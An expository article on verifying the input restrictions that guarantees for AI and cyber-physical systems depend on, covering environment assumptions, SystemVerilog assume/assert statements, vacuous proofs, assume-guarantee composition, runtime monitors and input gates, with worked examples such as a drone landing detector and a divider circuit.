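# Verifying restrictions on the inputs a deployed AI system can receive

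## What is an input restriction, and why do guarantees depend on one?

An input restriction is a stated limit on the inputs, or sequences of inputs, that an AI system may receive in deployment. It may be a range of sensor values, a kind of road or a set of permitted documents. Engineers state such limits because nearly everything they can show about an AI system, by mathematical proof or by testing, covers only the inputs they considered. A property shown this way is called a guarantee, and it usually depends on the restriction being met. Engineers must separately verify that the inputs arriving in deployment stay within the restriction. Verifying input restrictions draws on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise requirement, and on requirements engineering, the study of what a system is supposed to achieve in the world.

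*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) studies a simple case, a seven-kilogram drone that would carry defibrillators over populated city streets at a height of about 120 metres. If the drone loses its navigation but can still steer, its software must choose a place to land. The worst choice is a busy road, where a landing could kill several people. A neural network assigns one of eight labels to every pixel of the on-board camera's image, and the software looks for an area far from anything labelled as road or car. The network's training set, UAVid, contains 300 high-resolution drone photographs.

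Suppose a team tests such a detector only on daylight pictures, finds that it never proposes a zone with a road in it, and reports this as a guarantee. The system is the detector. Its environment is everything outside it that can affect its inputs, such as the streets, the traffic, the sun and the weather. The camera is also part of the environment if the team counts only the software as the system. Inputs reach the detector through an interface, which here is the stream of image frames. The input restriction is that the frames show the ground in daylight.

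Leaving that condition out would matter. When Guerin and colleagues ran their network on a drone picture from outside UAVid, taken at sunset, it clearly failed to find the roads. The evidence is thin, because it is one picture judged by eye. The drone was also flying at a different altitude from those in the training pictures, so the light may not be the whole cause. Still, the requirements they propose for emergency landing specify the city, the flight altitude, the time of day and the season.

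### A system, an environment and a property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists the three inputs that a verifier (the program that carries out a formal proof) needs: a model of the system, S, a model of the environment, E, and the property to verify, Φ. The verifier outputs YES if the system has the property in that environment. If it outputs NO, it usually also gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) writes the same task as E, M ⊨ P, where M is the system model, P is the property and ⊨ means "satisfies".

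The environment model E determines which inputs the answer covers. If E contains every picture a camera could deliver, the verifier returns NO for the landing detector, because E then includes an almost black frame taken over a road at night. An input restriction removes such frames from E, and the answer may then become YES, but only for the frames that remain. The method becomes worthless if the restriction is so strict that no real frame satisfies it, because every property then comes out true.

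E can safely allow more behaviour than the world can produce, because a YES then still covers everything the world does produce. Seshia and colleagues point out that this approach worked well for device drivers and similar software, where the interface is well defined. They expect it to fail for a car in rush-hour traffic, because such a permissive model would yield too many false counterexamples for the result to be usable, and it may be impossible even to list the variables the model should contain. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) acknowledges that, for formal verification in general, a faithful and sufficiently precise model of the environment may be out of reach in some settings.

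With a learned model, the data take over part of the environment's role. Wing proposes writing D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for the data, including data that M will receive only after deployment. She then asks how anyone can trust a description of data that nobody has seen. The assumptions behind D may well be the same ones used to build M, in which case any mistake in them would affect both the model and the proof. She suggests checking D with separate statistical methods, or starting with a description small enough for people to inspect by hand and refining it from there.

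### What the customer wants and what the world supplies

Requirements engineers developed a similar structure, starting from what the customer wants. *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, set it out in 1997. Zave later wrote that the paper shows that only the environment matters for requirements. A University of Waterloo course page, *Terminology*, reproduces the paper's definitions. A requirement describes the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. Domain knowledge describes the environment as it would be without the machine, or in spite of it. A specification is a property that programmers can implement directly and that helps to satisfy the requirement.

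Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the relation between them as

E, S ⊢ R

where E is the domain knowledge, S is now the specification (no longer the system), R is the requirement, and ⊢ means that R follows from what stands to its left. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

In Jackson's example, the requirement is that a lift car stops at the floor. The software can only switch the motor and read a sensor in the shaft, so meeting the requirement also depends on facts about the equipment. The sensor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor is switched off. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor turns on will stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears and the car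 coasts for 12 inches, it stops 3.75 inches too high. The program still meets its specification, but the requirement fails because a statement in E has become false.

Jackson insists that E and S must entail R, meaning that R follows from them with no further knowledge of the world. The implication "if E and S, then R" would not be enough, because it would be another claim about the environment that somebody would have to check. Every assumption the argument makes about the environment must therefore appear in E, where people can examine it.

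Jackson also separates events that the machine shares with the environment, such as the sensor turning on, from those that belong to the environment alone, and he allows a specification to mention only the shared ones. The drone's software shares pixel brightness with the world, so it can test a restriction on pixel values by itself. The position of the sun belongs to the environment alone, so the software can test "the sun is up" only through some measurement that reaches it. Jackson describes a lift customer who wants a request cancelled when the passenger who made it gets out early. No program can do this unless someone first changes the equipment, because nothing in an ordinary lift identifies individual passengers.

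The wording of a restriction needs the same care. Jackson asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. Similarly, the team has to decide whether dusk counts as daylight before a person or a program can tell whether the sunset picture broke the rule.

### From a model to the real machine

A correct proof about a program may not be enough to establish what happens in the world. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes a robot that searches a grid for a human. The paper proves that the control program either registers a sighting of the human or takes the robot to every square. To conclude that the robot actually finds the human, one must also assume that its sensors detect humans accurately and that its motors work.

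Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, turn this step into a general definition for cyber-physical systems, machines such as cars and drones in which software controls physical equipment. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model and of the material used to build it. An operational guarantee is a property of the real machine in its real surroundings. An assumption connects the two:

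(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the landing detector |
|---|---|---|
| m | the model that engineers analyse | the network as the team tested it |
| x | material from before deployment, such as training data or calibration logs | the daylight pictures |
| w | the real system | the detector on board a particular drone |
| e | the conditions during operation | this city, this evening, this weather |
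| u | all four together: (w, e, m, x) | one flight, paired with the tests behind it |
| Ĝ | the abstract guarantee, true or false of m and x | no proposed zone in the tests contains a road |
| G | the operational guarantee, true or false of w and e | no proposed zone on this flight contains a road |
| A | the assumption, true or false of u | the frames on this flight resemble the test pictures |

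The remaining signs are ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "implies". In words: if the model has the property, and the assumption is true of this model, this data, this machine and these surroundings, then the real machine has the property there. If A is false, nothing follows about G either way. The detector might label a dusk picture perfectly well, but the tests give no reason to expect it. (Li and colleagues also call an assumption a "necessary condition" for a guarantee, which is too strong if taken literally. It is necessary for the argument, and the property may hold by luck without it.)

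They require that an assumption can be true, which excludes a restriction that no input satisfies, since anything can be proved under it. They also require that an assumption can be false, which excludes phrases such as "the environment behaves reasonably", since no observation could contradict them. An input restriction is only one part of A. Even in perfect daylight, the guarantee does not carry over if the network on the drone differs from the one the team tested.

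### Which assumptions engineers write down

Li and colleagues then surveyed the assumptions that researchers in the field make. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 deal with verification, 36 with control and 25 with runtime assurance, meaning methods that keep a guarantee in force during operation. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand, using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from the material. In open coding, they marked each guarantee, the assumptions behind it and any statement of what happens when an assumption fails. They looked for phrases like "subject to" and "provided that" as well as the word "assume". In axial coding, they merged the labels into 14 tags for assumptions and 9 for guarantees, and in selective coding they sorted the assumption tags into four categories. To check consistency, they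 coded a sample of 10 to 20 percent twice.

An assumption could have several tags, so the shares below are of the 637 tag assignments, not the 423 assumptions. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Category | What it covers | Share | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeling | abstraction of the system, validity of the model, properties of neural networks | 53.8% | 343 |
| External constraints | surroundings and other agents, human behaviour, faults, fixed tools such as simulators | 19.0% | 121 |
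| Physical | dynamics, actuators, starting states, timing | 18.7% | 119 |
| Interface and estimation | sensing and perception | 8.5% | 54 |

Input restrictions fall mostly into two categories, "external constraints" and "interface and estimation". Fixed tools and prior data account for 10.0 percentage points of the external share. Excluding these, about one tag in six concerns how the surroundings behave or what the sensors output.

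Safety is the most common guarantee in the survey, with 27 percent of the guarantee tags, and a missed obstacle or stale detection can obviously make a car or drone unsafe. Yet assumptions about perception appear less often behind safety guarantees than behind guarantees of feasibility or performance. Li and colleagues conclude that many papers assume accurate sensing without stating it. Explicit assumptions about neural networks are rarer still, because most authors treat the network as another smooth function. Yang and Ozay do state an assumption about sensing precisely. Their safety proof holds if at most k measurements go missing in every window of m. This is an input restriction on a sequence, and a simple counter could check it.

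The survey acknowledges some limits. Its broad "system abstraction" tag, 35.5 percent of the total, may include assumptions about sensing that belonged elsewhere. The survey also excluded research on security and on interaction with humans, two areas where inputs are the main concern, and page limits may explain some of the omissions. The figures describe published research, and the documentation of deployed systems may be better or worse.

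### Enforced, monitored or only assumed

A restriction that someone has written down can stand in one of three ways, and the landing detector has room for all of them.

Engineers can enforce an input restriction by building the interface so that an input outside the restriction cannot reach the system. Guerin and colleagues work with frames of 3840 by 2160 pixels. A conversion step between the camera and the network could bring every frame to that size and force every colour value into the permitted range. The restriction then holds whatever the camera delivers, provided the conversion step is correct.

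They can monitor the restriction. For example, an altimeter can show when the drone leaves the range of heights in the test pictures, and the software can then reject the proposed landing zone. The drone may still fly at the wrong height, but the software will detect it. The monitor that Guerin and colleagues built checks the network's answer instead of the restriction. It runs the network several times with random parts switched off and rejects a landing zone if the road score, with a margin for the spread between runs, is too high.

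They can also merely assume the restriction holds. In the example, daylight is only assumed as long as nothing on the drone measures the light. Adding a light sensor would make the restriction a monitored one. A lock that prevents take-off at night would enforce a limit on the hour, which is a different restriction because a storm can darken the streets at noon.

A single system will often mix these. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Its operational design domain, the set of conditions it was designed for, includes a fully visible runway, clear daylight and no fog or rain. Their monitor for these conditions checks only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the dataset has no information on lighting or weather. When they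 digitally altered the 2,212 test images, the network's error rate rose from 20.2 percent to 29.3 percent under the heaviest fog and to 60.5 percent under the strongest change in brightness. These were artificial effects on synthetic pictures, so the rates are weak evidence about real weather. The monitor could not detect the changes, because position and attitude stayed the same. Detecting them required a second monitor, which measured brightness and other properties of the image.

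## How does an environment assumption differ from a monitored assertion?

An environment assumption is a condition that a proof or test takes as given. A monitored assertion is a condition that some component checks while the system runs, reporting any failure. The same condition can be either one, depending on how engineers use it. For example, if a test of a drone assumes daylight, adding a light sensor to check for daylight during flight would turn that assumption into a monitored assertion.

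A division circuit, for example, might receive two whole numbers from 0 to 255, a dividend a and a divisor b, and return a quotient q and a remainder r. For 17 divided by 5, the quotient is 3 and the remainder is 2. In every correct division, the remainder is smaller than the divisor. This is impossible when b is zero, because r cannot be less than zero. Guaranteeing that r is smaller than b therefore requires restricting the inputs so that b is never zero.

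### One condition in a proof and in a simulation

Hardware engineers can write both conditions in SystemVerilog, a standard language for designing and checking digital circuits. Leaving out the clock signal that fixes when the tool looks, the two lines are:

```
assume property (b != 0);
assert property (r < b);
```

The sign != means "is not equal to". In a formal proof, the tool considers every possible run of the circuit, meaning every sequence of inputs together with the outputs they produce. Mehta (2014), in *‘assume’ and Formal (Static Functional ) Verification*, explains that without constraints the tool explores all combinations of inputs and may stop before finishing if there are too many. A single division has 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of a and b. The assume line removes the 256 pairs in which b is zero. The tool then searches the remaining 65,280 for a pair that makes r < b false.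 If it finds one, it displays the pair as a counterexample, and if none exists, the assertion is proved. YosysHQ's *Formal extensions to Verilog*, which documents an open-source proof tool, describes an assertion as "something the solver will try to make false", while every run the solver produces satisfies all the assumptions.

The tool never checks whether the assumption is true in the real world. YosysHQ's *Property Checking with SystemVerilog Assertions* states this explicitly and counts writing assumptions among the most error-prone tasks in formal verification. One reason is that a counterexample may come from either a design bug or a missing assumption on an input, as the documentation of the hardware project Open Secura warns. Without the assume line, for example, the tool would return a counterexample with b = 0 for a correct divider. An engineer who has seen many counterexamples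 caused by missing assumptions may be tempted to add assumptions until the proof passes.

In simulation, by contrast, engineers feed the circuit particular inputs, and the simulator evaluates both lines on those inputs. If a test sets b to zero, the simulator reports a failed assumption, just as it would a failed assertion. According to the tutorial site VLSI Verify, such a failure often indicates a badly written test. In principle, a simulator could also use the assumption to avoid generating zeros, but *Assertion Statements* (Cerny, Dudani and colleagues, 2015) reports that commercial simulators seldom offer this.

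SystemVerilog has two more keywords, cover and restrict. A cover statement makes the tool look for an example of some behaviour. A restrict statement excludes runs from a proof, as assume does, but simulators ignore it. Engineers use restrict to split a hard proof into easier ones, for instance by first proving the divider correct for divisors below 16. If they used assume for this, the simulator would report a failure for every larger divisor, even though larger divisors are legitimate.

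| Statement | In a formal proof | In a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| assume b != 0 | deletes every run in which b is zero | reports a failure if a test sets b to zero |
| assert r < b | succeeds if no remaining run violates it | reports a failure if a test run violates it |
| cover b == 1 | succeeds if some remaining run has b = 1 | counts how often the tests reach b = 1 |
| restrict b < 16 | deletes every run in which b is 16 or more | has no effect |

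The same assume line is an environment assumption in the proof and a monitored assertion in the simulation, but the simulator checks it only against the test inputs. The line doesn't normally become part of the finished circuit. If a customer's equipment later sends a zero for b, nothing reports it unless engineers have built in a comparator to check b.

### Assumptions that leave nothing to check

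An assumption that deletes too many runs lets a proof succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a second engineer wants to study how the divider behaves on a zero divisor and adds this line to the same file:

```
assume property (b < 1);
```

Each assumption makes sense alone, but together they rule out every value of b. One requires b to be below 1, and zero is the only such whole number the circuit can receive, but the other excludes zero. The tool therefore has no runs to search for a counterexample, so it finds none and reports every assertion as proved, even a false one such as "1 equals 2". Engineers call this a vacuous proof.

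Contradictions in real designs are harder to spot. According to a blog post from Siemens, which sells verification tools, engineers lose track of signals because they pass through a lot of logic and change names between parts of a design. The same problem occurs in mathematics. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) used AI agents to translate a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The translation of one entry, on the zeros of the Fresnel functions, passed a check in which a language model compared its meaning with the original, but a later review of the proof showed that two of the hypotheses contradicted each other. Mei and Douglas now also run a mechanical test, in which they replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and see whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on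 the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. An engineer can test the divider in the same way by asserting that 1 equals 2. If the tool proves it, the assumptions rule out every run.

A proof can also be vacuous when plenty of runs remain. Suppose the divider has an error flag, and the engineer writes:

```
assert property (b == 0 |-> error);
```

The arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right side". Under the assumption that b is not zero, the left side is never true, so the tool proves the assertion even for a divider whose error flag is broken. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts that Beer and colleagues described this problem in 2001 and gave an efficient way to detect it. Commercial proof tools now include such a check as standard. *LASA* (2025) gives the formal definition: a system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula is true of the system and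 some part of the formula has no effect on its truth. A part can be tested by replacing it with "true" and then with "false". For the divider, "if b is zero, then true" and "if b is zero, then false" both hold in every run the assumption allows, so the error flag makes no difference to the result.

An error flag for an input restriction is useful only when the restriction fails, but assuming that the restriction holds excludes every run in which it fails. The engineer needs a separate proof, without the assumption, to show that the flag works.

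Cover statements expose many of these mistakes, because they succeed only if the tool can produce a run that satisfies them. With the two contradictory assumptions, every cover statement fails, even one that any run would satisfy. With b != 0 alone, a cover for b == 0 fails, which shows that the assertion about the error flag has not been tested. If somebody had written b > 1 by mistake, most cover statements would succeed, but the one for b == 1 would fail, showing that the proof skips division by one.

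A failed cover needs some care in reading. YosysHQ's tool searches only a set number of steps, so a failure may just mean that the behaviour takes longer to appear. Other tools can prove that no run ever reaches it, according to FVM's *Assert/assume/cover*, the documentation of a University of Seville tool. A successful cover shows that one run survives, which says little about the others, and engineers must think of the situations to ask for. (Instead of guessing an assumption and probing it this way, they can sometimes compute the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition under which the guarantee holds.)

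Cover statements don't help much when an assumption constrains the output. If the engineer assumes r < b, the tool removes exactly the runs in which the divider goes wrong. A cover for b == 7 may still succeed, since the divider may get some divisions by 7 right. FVM therefore advises engineers to make assumptions only about inputs.

Even an assumption about inputs can hide a fault. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, had language models translate the written requirements of four hardware designs into assumptions and assertions. One design was a queue that releases items in the order they arrived, and its description barred the producer from adding an item while the queue is full. One model turned this rule into an assumption, which is a natural reading because the producer can always wait. But a proof under that assumption does not cover what the queue does if an item arrives anyway, and a vacuity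 check found two of the model's assertions vacuous.

Across the four designs, a team that trusted the proofs of AI-written assertions would have certified 56 of 244 violated requirements, or 23 percent. Not all of these were due to bad assumptions, since the count includes other errors such as wrong timing and misread conditions. Shashank had also planted contradictions and ambiguities in the designs, which probably made the task harder than usual.

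### When one component's assumption is another's assertion

Whether an assumption is safe depends on what supplies the input. Suppose the divider computes averages, and a second component sends it the sum of some sensor readings and their number. If that component sends nothing until it has counted at least one reading, engineers can prove that it never sends a zero divisor. They can then combine the two proofs by the assume-guarantee rule:

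1. M₁ ⊨ A ⇒ P
2. M₂ ⊨ A
3. Therefore M₁ ∥ M₂ ⊨ P

M₁ is the divider, M₂ is the counting component, and M₁ ∥ M₂ is the two connected and running together. A is the assumption that b is not zero, and P is the property that r is smaller than b. If the divider has P under assumption A, and the counting component always satisfies A, then the combination has P without any assumption about b. Engineers write b != 0 in an assume statement when they verify the divider, and in an assert statement when they verify the counting component.

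Dividing the work like this forces engineers to decide which side is responsible for each rule. *Its the Methodology Stupid* gives an example of two rules that a slow divider circuit might need: a request signal must stay on until an acknowledgement arrives, and the acknowledgement must arrive within 16 clock cycles. The first rule belongs in an assumption because the request comes from outside the circuit, while the second belongs in an assertion because the circuit itself sends the acknowledgement. An engineer in a hurry might mistakenly put both rules into one assertion.

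The first premise also depends on timing. In Shashank's definition, P must hold at a given step if A has held at every step up to and including that one. A zero divisor at step 5 therefore ends the guarantee from step 5 onward. A simple divider would probably give correct answers again at step 6, but one that stores intermediate results might not, and the proof doesn't cover step 6 for either.

Proving the second premise requires a model of component 2. If the divisor comes from a person at a keyboard or a sensor in a river, component 2 is the outside world. Nobody has a complete description of the world to give to a proof tool, so nobody can prove that the world always satisfies A. The proof of the divider remains valid, but it covers only the case where b is not zero.

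The rule shows how the three options from the previous section differ. Engineers can enforce A by placing a small circuit in front of the divider to replace zero with one and pass on every other number. This circuit is then component 2, and engineers can prove the second premise for it whatever input it receives, though an answer computed with the wrong divisor may be useless to the customer. They can monitor A with a comparator, which leaves the premise unproved but detects violations of A. Or they can take A on trust, perhaps with a line in the manual telling customers not to send zeros.

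Shashank uses a proof tool to find out which of a system's rules depend on trust. The example is a software agent that handles returned goods, in which a language model proposes each action and ordinary program code decides whether to carry it out. The proof tool treats the model's proposal as an unrestricted input. If a rule holds for every possible proposal, the code enforces it. If the rule holds only as long as the proposals themselves respect it, Shashank calls it "delegated", and it is guaranteed only until a proposal breaks it. In these terms, adding the small circuit in front of the divider changes r < b from a delegated rule to an enforced one.

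### An alarm in place of a proof

Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, start from the same difficulty. A team can verify "A implies G" before deployment, where G is the guarantee, but cannot check A until the environment is fixed. They propose adding a monitor for A, which changes the specification to

(A ⇒ G) ∧ (¬A ⇒ Alarm)

where ¬ means "not". For the divider this reads: if b is not zero, the remainder is smaller than b, and if b is zero, an alarm sounds. With the assumption alone, any behaviour at all is acceptable when b is zero, including a plausible wrong answer. The monitor does nothing to make A true, but it ensures that a failure of A does not pass unnoticed. At least, it does so if it can observe A. Sokolsky and colleagues describe a way to build such monitors and to verify them against A, and they also show that some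 violations escape detection.

Their example is a program that calculates the distance travelled from a stream of GPS readings. The assumption A is the input format. Each reading stands on its own line and consists of a timestamp, a latitude and a longitude. The timestamp is a non-negative whole number, the latitude lies between −90 and 90, and the longitude between −180 and 180. Timestamps never decrease. (They may repeat, which is harmless for distance. If somebody extended the program to calculate speed, it would divide by the time between two readings, and the format would permit a zero divisor. An assumption that is good enough for one guarantee may be too weak for the next.)

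They wrote two versions of the code that reads the data. One reads number by number, skipping all spaces and line breaks, and takes the next three numbers in the stream to be a reading. The other reads line by line, taking the first three numbers on each line and ignoring anything after them. Both are correct for data in the agreed format.

A standard library reads the input, and Sokolsky and colleagues treat it as a black box, so their monitor can observe only the numbers the library passes to the program. They derive the monitor's basic structure automatically from the program's code and add the limits on the values by hand. Before deployment, they also check that no correctly formatted input can set off an alarm. Both versions of the program pass this check, and their monitors are identical.

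Then the environment changes. In one scenario somebody installs a better sensor, which adds the altitude to every reading. Suppose the stream is now

```
100  48.20  16.37  171
101  48.21  16.37  172
```

The number-by-number version reads the first three numbers correctly. It then reads the altitude, 171, as the next timestamp and the real timestamp, 101, as a latitude. No latitude exceeds 90, so the monitor raises an alarm. The following values are also misaligned, and the resulting series of alarms shows the operator that the problem is systematic. The line-by-line version ignores the fourth number and keeps calculating the right distance.

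In the other scenario, the sender drops the line breaks, as it might for streaming. The number-by-number version skips line breaks, so it is unaffected. The line-by-line version receives the whole journey as a single line, takes the first three numbers and discards the rest. That leaves it with only one reading, so there is no distance to add and the total stays at zero. The monitor raises no alarm because every number it checked was within its limits.

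| | Sensor adds the altitude | Sender removes the line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Number-by-number version | catches it: wrong values, repeated alarms | tolerates it: right distance, no alarm |
| Line-by-line version | tolerates it: right distance, no alarm | misses it: wrong distance, no alarm |

Both changes violate A, so under the formula the monitor should raise an alarm in all four cells, but it does so in only one. The lack of an alarm is welcome in two of the other cells, where an alarm would interrupt a working program, but dangerous in the third. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest ending each stream with the number of readings it contains, so that the program can detect lost readings. Engineers could also place the monitor inside the library, where it could check the raw text, but this requires detailed knowledge of how the library works.

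The paper contains only this one small program and no measurements, so it cannot show how common missed violations are in practice. It does show how to find them, by calculating which inputs violate the agreed format and still satisfy the monitor. Sokolsky and colleagues consider it harder to determine which of those inputs do any damage.

### Monitors that rely on assumptions themselves

A monitor can also use an assumption to reach conclusions that its observations alone would not support. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, give the monitor a property to judge and a model K of how the system and its surroundings behave. K is the assumption. After each observation, the monitor considers all the runs of K that agree with what it has seen so far. It then asks whether all of these runs satisfy the property and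 whether all of them violate it. The answers give four verdicts:

| Do all compatible runs satisfy the property? | Do all compatible runs violate it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | satisfied under the assumption |
| no | yes | violated under the assumption |
| no | no | unknown |
| yes | yes | assumption broken |

No run can both satisfy and violate a property, so both answers in the last row can be "yes" only if no compatible run is left, which makes both statements vacuously true. In a proof, an empty set of runs silently makes every assertion pass, but the four-verdict monitor reports it as a conflict between the assumption and the observations.

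One of their examples applies directly to the divider. Suppose the property is that the divisor is never zero, and the assumption K is that it is zero at most once, perhaps while the equipment that supplies the numbers is starting up. The monitor also has a reset, after which it judges the property from that moment on but remembers what happened earlier.

| Step | Divisor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
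| 1 | 4 | unknown: a zero may still come |
| 2 | 0 | violated |
| 3 | 7 | violated: the zero at step 2 still counts |
| 4 | 5, with a reset | satisfied: K allows no further zero |
| 5 | 9 | satisfied |
| 6 | 0 | assumption broken |

At step 4 the monitor reports that no zero will ever arrive again. This verdict depends on K, since observation alone could never establish it. Without K, the monitor would output "unknown" for as long as no zero arrived. The verdict proves wrong at step 6. "Satisfied under the assumption" is therefore a conditional statement, like the proof of the divider.

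In return, the monitor can give warnings early. Cimatti and colleagues model a factory line where bottles receive one ingredient at the first position and another at the second, and must contain both when they reach the third. A fault that the monitor cannot observe sometimes stops the filling. In one run, the fault occurs at step 4. The monitor that uses the factory model reports a violation at step 6, because a bottle that has missed an ingredient will never get it. A monitor without the model reports the violation at step 10, when the bad bottle has reached the third position.

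They also tried 55 common specification patterns on random runs, with an assumption that limited how often a certain event could occur. With the assumption, fifteen of the monitors could reach a verdict earlier, and eight could decide properties that no monitor can decide without it. All the random runs obeyed the assumption, though, so the experiment shows the benefit of a correct assumption but doesn't measure the effect of a wrong one.

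In a second example, from *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* by Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, a water tank should reach 100 degrees within seven steps of being switched on. K states that the temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater works. If the water is below 40 degrees after four steps, even the fastest heating K allows cannot bring it to 100 in the remaining three, so the monitor reports the violation three steps early. Suppose a technician has installed a stronger heating element without updating K. The water is at 35 degrees after four steps, and the monitor reports a violation. One step later the water is at 65 degrees, a rise that K does not allow, and the verdict changes to "assumption broken". The tank may still reach 100 degrees on time, in which case an operator who shut it down at the first alarm would have done so unnecessarily.

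The monitor detected the new element only because the temperature reading contradicted K. If the thermometer were faulty and showed only half of every rise, a 30-degree increase would appear as 15 degrees. That is within the limits of K, so the monitor would keep using K even though it was no longer true.

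## Which input restrictions can be enforced at the interface?

Engineers can enforce a restriction at the interface if a program can decide, from the input alone, whether the input meets it. Such a program is a gate. It stands between the environment and the system, lets through the inputs that meet the restriction, and rejects or alters the rest. Suppose a GPS receiver on a drone sends messages with a time, a latitude and a longitude. A gate could decide each of these restrictions:

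| Kind | Example | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Type | the time is a whole number | checks that the field holds only digits |
| Range | the latitude lies between −90 and 90 | makes two comparisons |
| Length | a message has at most 40 characters | counts them |
| Grammar | the agreed fields come in the agreed order, with a line break at the end | reads the characters one by one against the rule |
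| Permitted values | the message names one of four known receivers | compares the name with four entries |
| Signature | the message comes from the holder of a certain secret key | does a calculation with the matching public key |

These checks give exact results, unlike a filter that looks for hostile instructions in a prompt or a statistical test of whether a picture resembles the training data. A correct gate never accepts a latitude of 171 degrees. But if the drone is at latitude 47.20 and the receiver reports 48.20, about 111 kilometres too far north, the message still passes all six checks.

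Even a check made of two comparisons can let an invalid value through. Computers represent the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero, with a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is above or below a number returns "false". A gate that rejects a latitude if it is below −90 or above 90 therefore lets NaN through, while a gate that accepts a latitude only if it is at least −90 and at most 90 blocks it.

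### Recognising the whole input first

Documents, web pages and database queries are harder to check than a single number because they have structure. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argue for handling such inputs with language-theoretic security. This approach treats all the valid inputs to a program as a formal language, meaning a set of strings that a grammar defines. A recogniser is a program that accepts every string in the language and rejects all others. The system should act on an input only after the recogniser has accepted all of it. If the system checks and acts on one piece at a time, a hostile input can do damage before any check fails.

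The grammar determines how powerful the recogniser must be. For a GPS message with fixed fields, the recogniser only has to track which field it is reading, so a fixed amount of memory is enough. Computer scientists call such a language regular. If the input can contain lists inside lists, the recogniser must track how many brackets are still open. No fixed amount of memory is enough for every depth, so it needs a stack, a memory that grows with the nesting. Programmers often overlook this difference and screen SQL database queries with regular expressions, a notation for regular languages, although SQL allows nesting. Sassaman and colleagues give this as one reason why SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts pieces of a query into an ordinary form field, has been so successful.

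Some restrictions are beyond any recogniser. Suppose the inputs are programs and the restriction is that each one eventually stops. Imagine a gate G that could always decide this. Someone could then write a program D that does the following:

1. D reads the text of a program.
2. D uses G to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input.
3. If G's answer is yes, D runs forever. If the answer is no, D stops.

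When the program D receives its own text, it stops exactly if the gate G answers that it won't. G is therefore wrong about D, so no gate can decide the restriction for every program. This is the halting problem that the article's title refers to. It matters in practice because an input format can turn into a programming language as its designers add features. According to Sassaman and colleagues, SQL became one when it gained a clause for recursive queries, and HTML, the language of web pages, became one with version 5.

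Engineers can usually replace an undecidable restriction with a stricter one that a gate can decide. A gate could accept only programs without loops or recursion, or run each program in isolation for a thousand steps and reject it if it has not finished. Either gate will reject some harmless programs. For SQL, Sassaman and colleagues recommend defining the small part of the language that an application needs from its users and automatically generating a recogniser for that part.

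The gate must also read the input the same way as the system behind it. Sassaman, Patterson and Dan Kaminsky tested this on certificates, the signed files browsers use to verify a website's identity. One certificate had four entries in its name field: an attacker's own site, two banks, and an asterisk standing for any name. The software library OpenSSL returned only the first entry. Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for every site. An issuer that checked the name with OpenSSL would have seen only the attacker's site and could have given the certificate a genuine signature.

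A program can decide whether two grammars define the same set of inputs if the languages are regular or among the simpler kinds of nested language. No general method exists for more complex languages, which is a strong reason to keep formats simple. Engineers can also avoid comparing parsers by having the gate pass on the values it extracted instead of the original text. A gate that checked the raw text line by line would have protected the GPS program of Sokolsky and colleagues, which lost a whole journey when the line breaks disappeared.

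### A small network behind a gate

Range checks are especially useful for a neural network when someone has proved a theorem about the inputs inside the ranges. Take a network with two inputs and one output:

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 relu(x₂)

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose x₁ is the speed of a car and x₂ the speed of the car ahead, both in tens of metres per second, and y is the gap the car should keep, in tens of metres. The input restriction is that x₁ lies between 0 and 2, and x₂ between 1 and 3. Engineers call such a set of ranges a box. They can bound the output by working through the formula with the ends of the ranges:

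1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0 − 3 = −3 and at most 2 − 1 = 1, so relu(x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 1.
2. Since x₂ is positive, relu(x₂) lies between 1 and 3, and half of it lies between 0.5 and 1.5.
3. Adding the two, y lies between 0.5 and 2.5.

This proves that y is at most 2.5 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box. The bound is loose because the first step uses x₂ = 1 and the second uses x₂ = 3. Splitting the problem into two cases gives the tightest possible bound, 1.5. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is at most 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then y = 0.5x₂, which is also at most 1.5.

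If the input (5, 1) arrives, the formula gives 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only inputs in the box. The gate can reject the input, but then the car has no usable speed reading and needs a fallback. Or it can clamp x₁, replacing 5 with the largest permitted value, 2. The network then returns 1.5, and the theorem applies.

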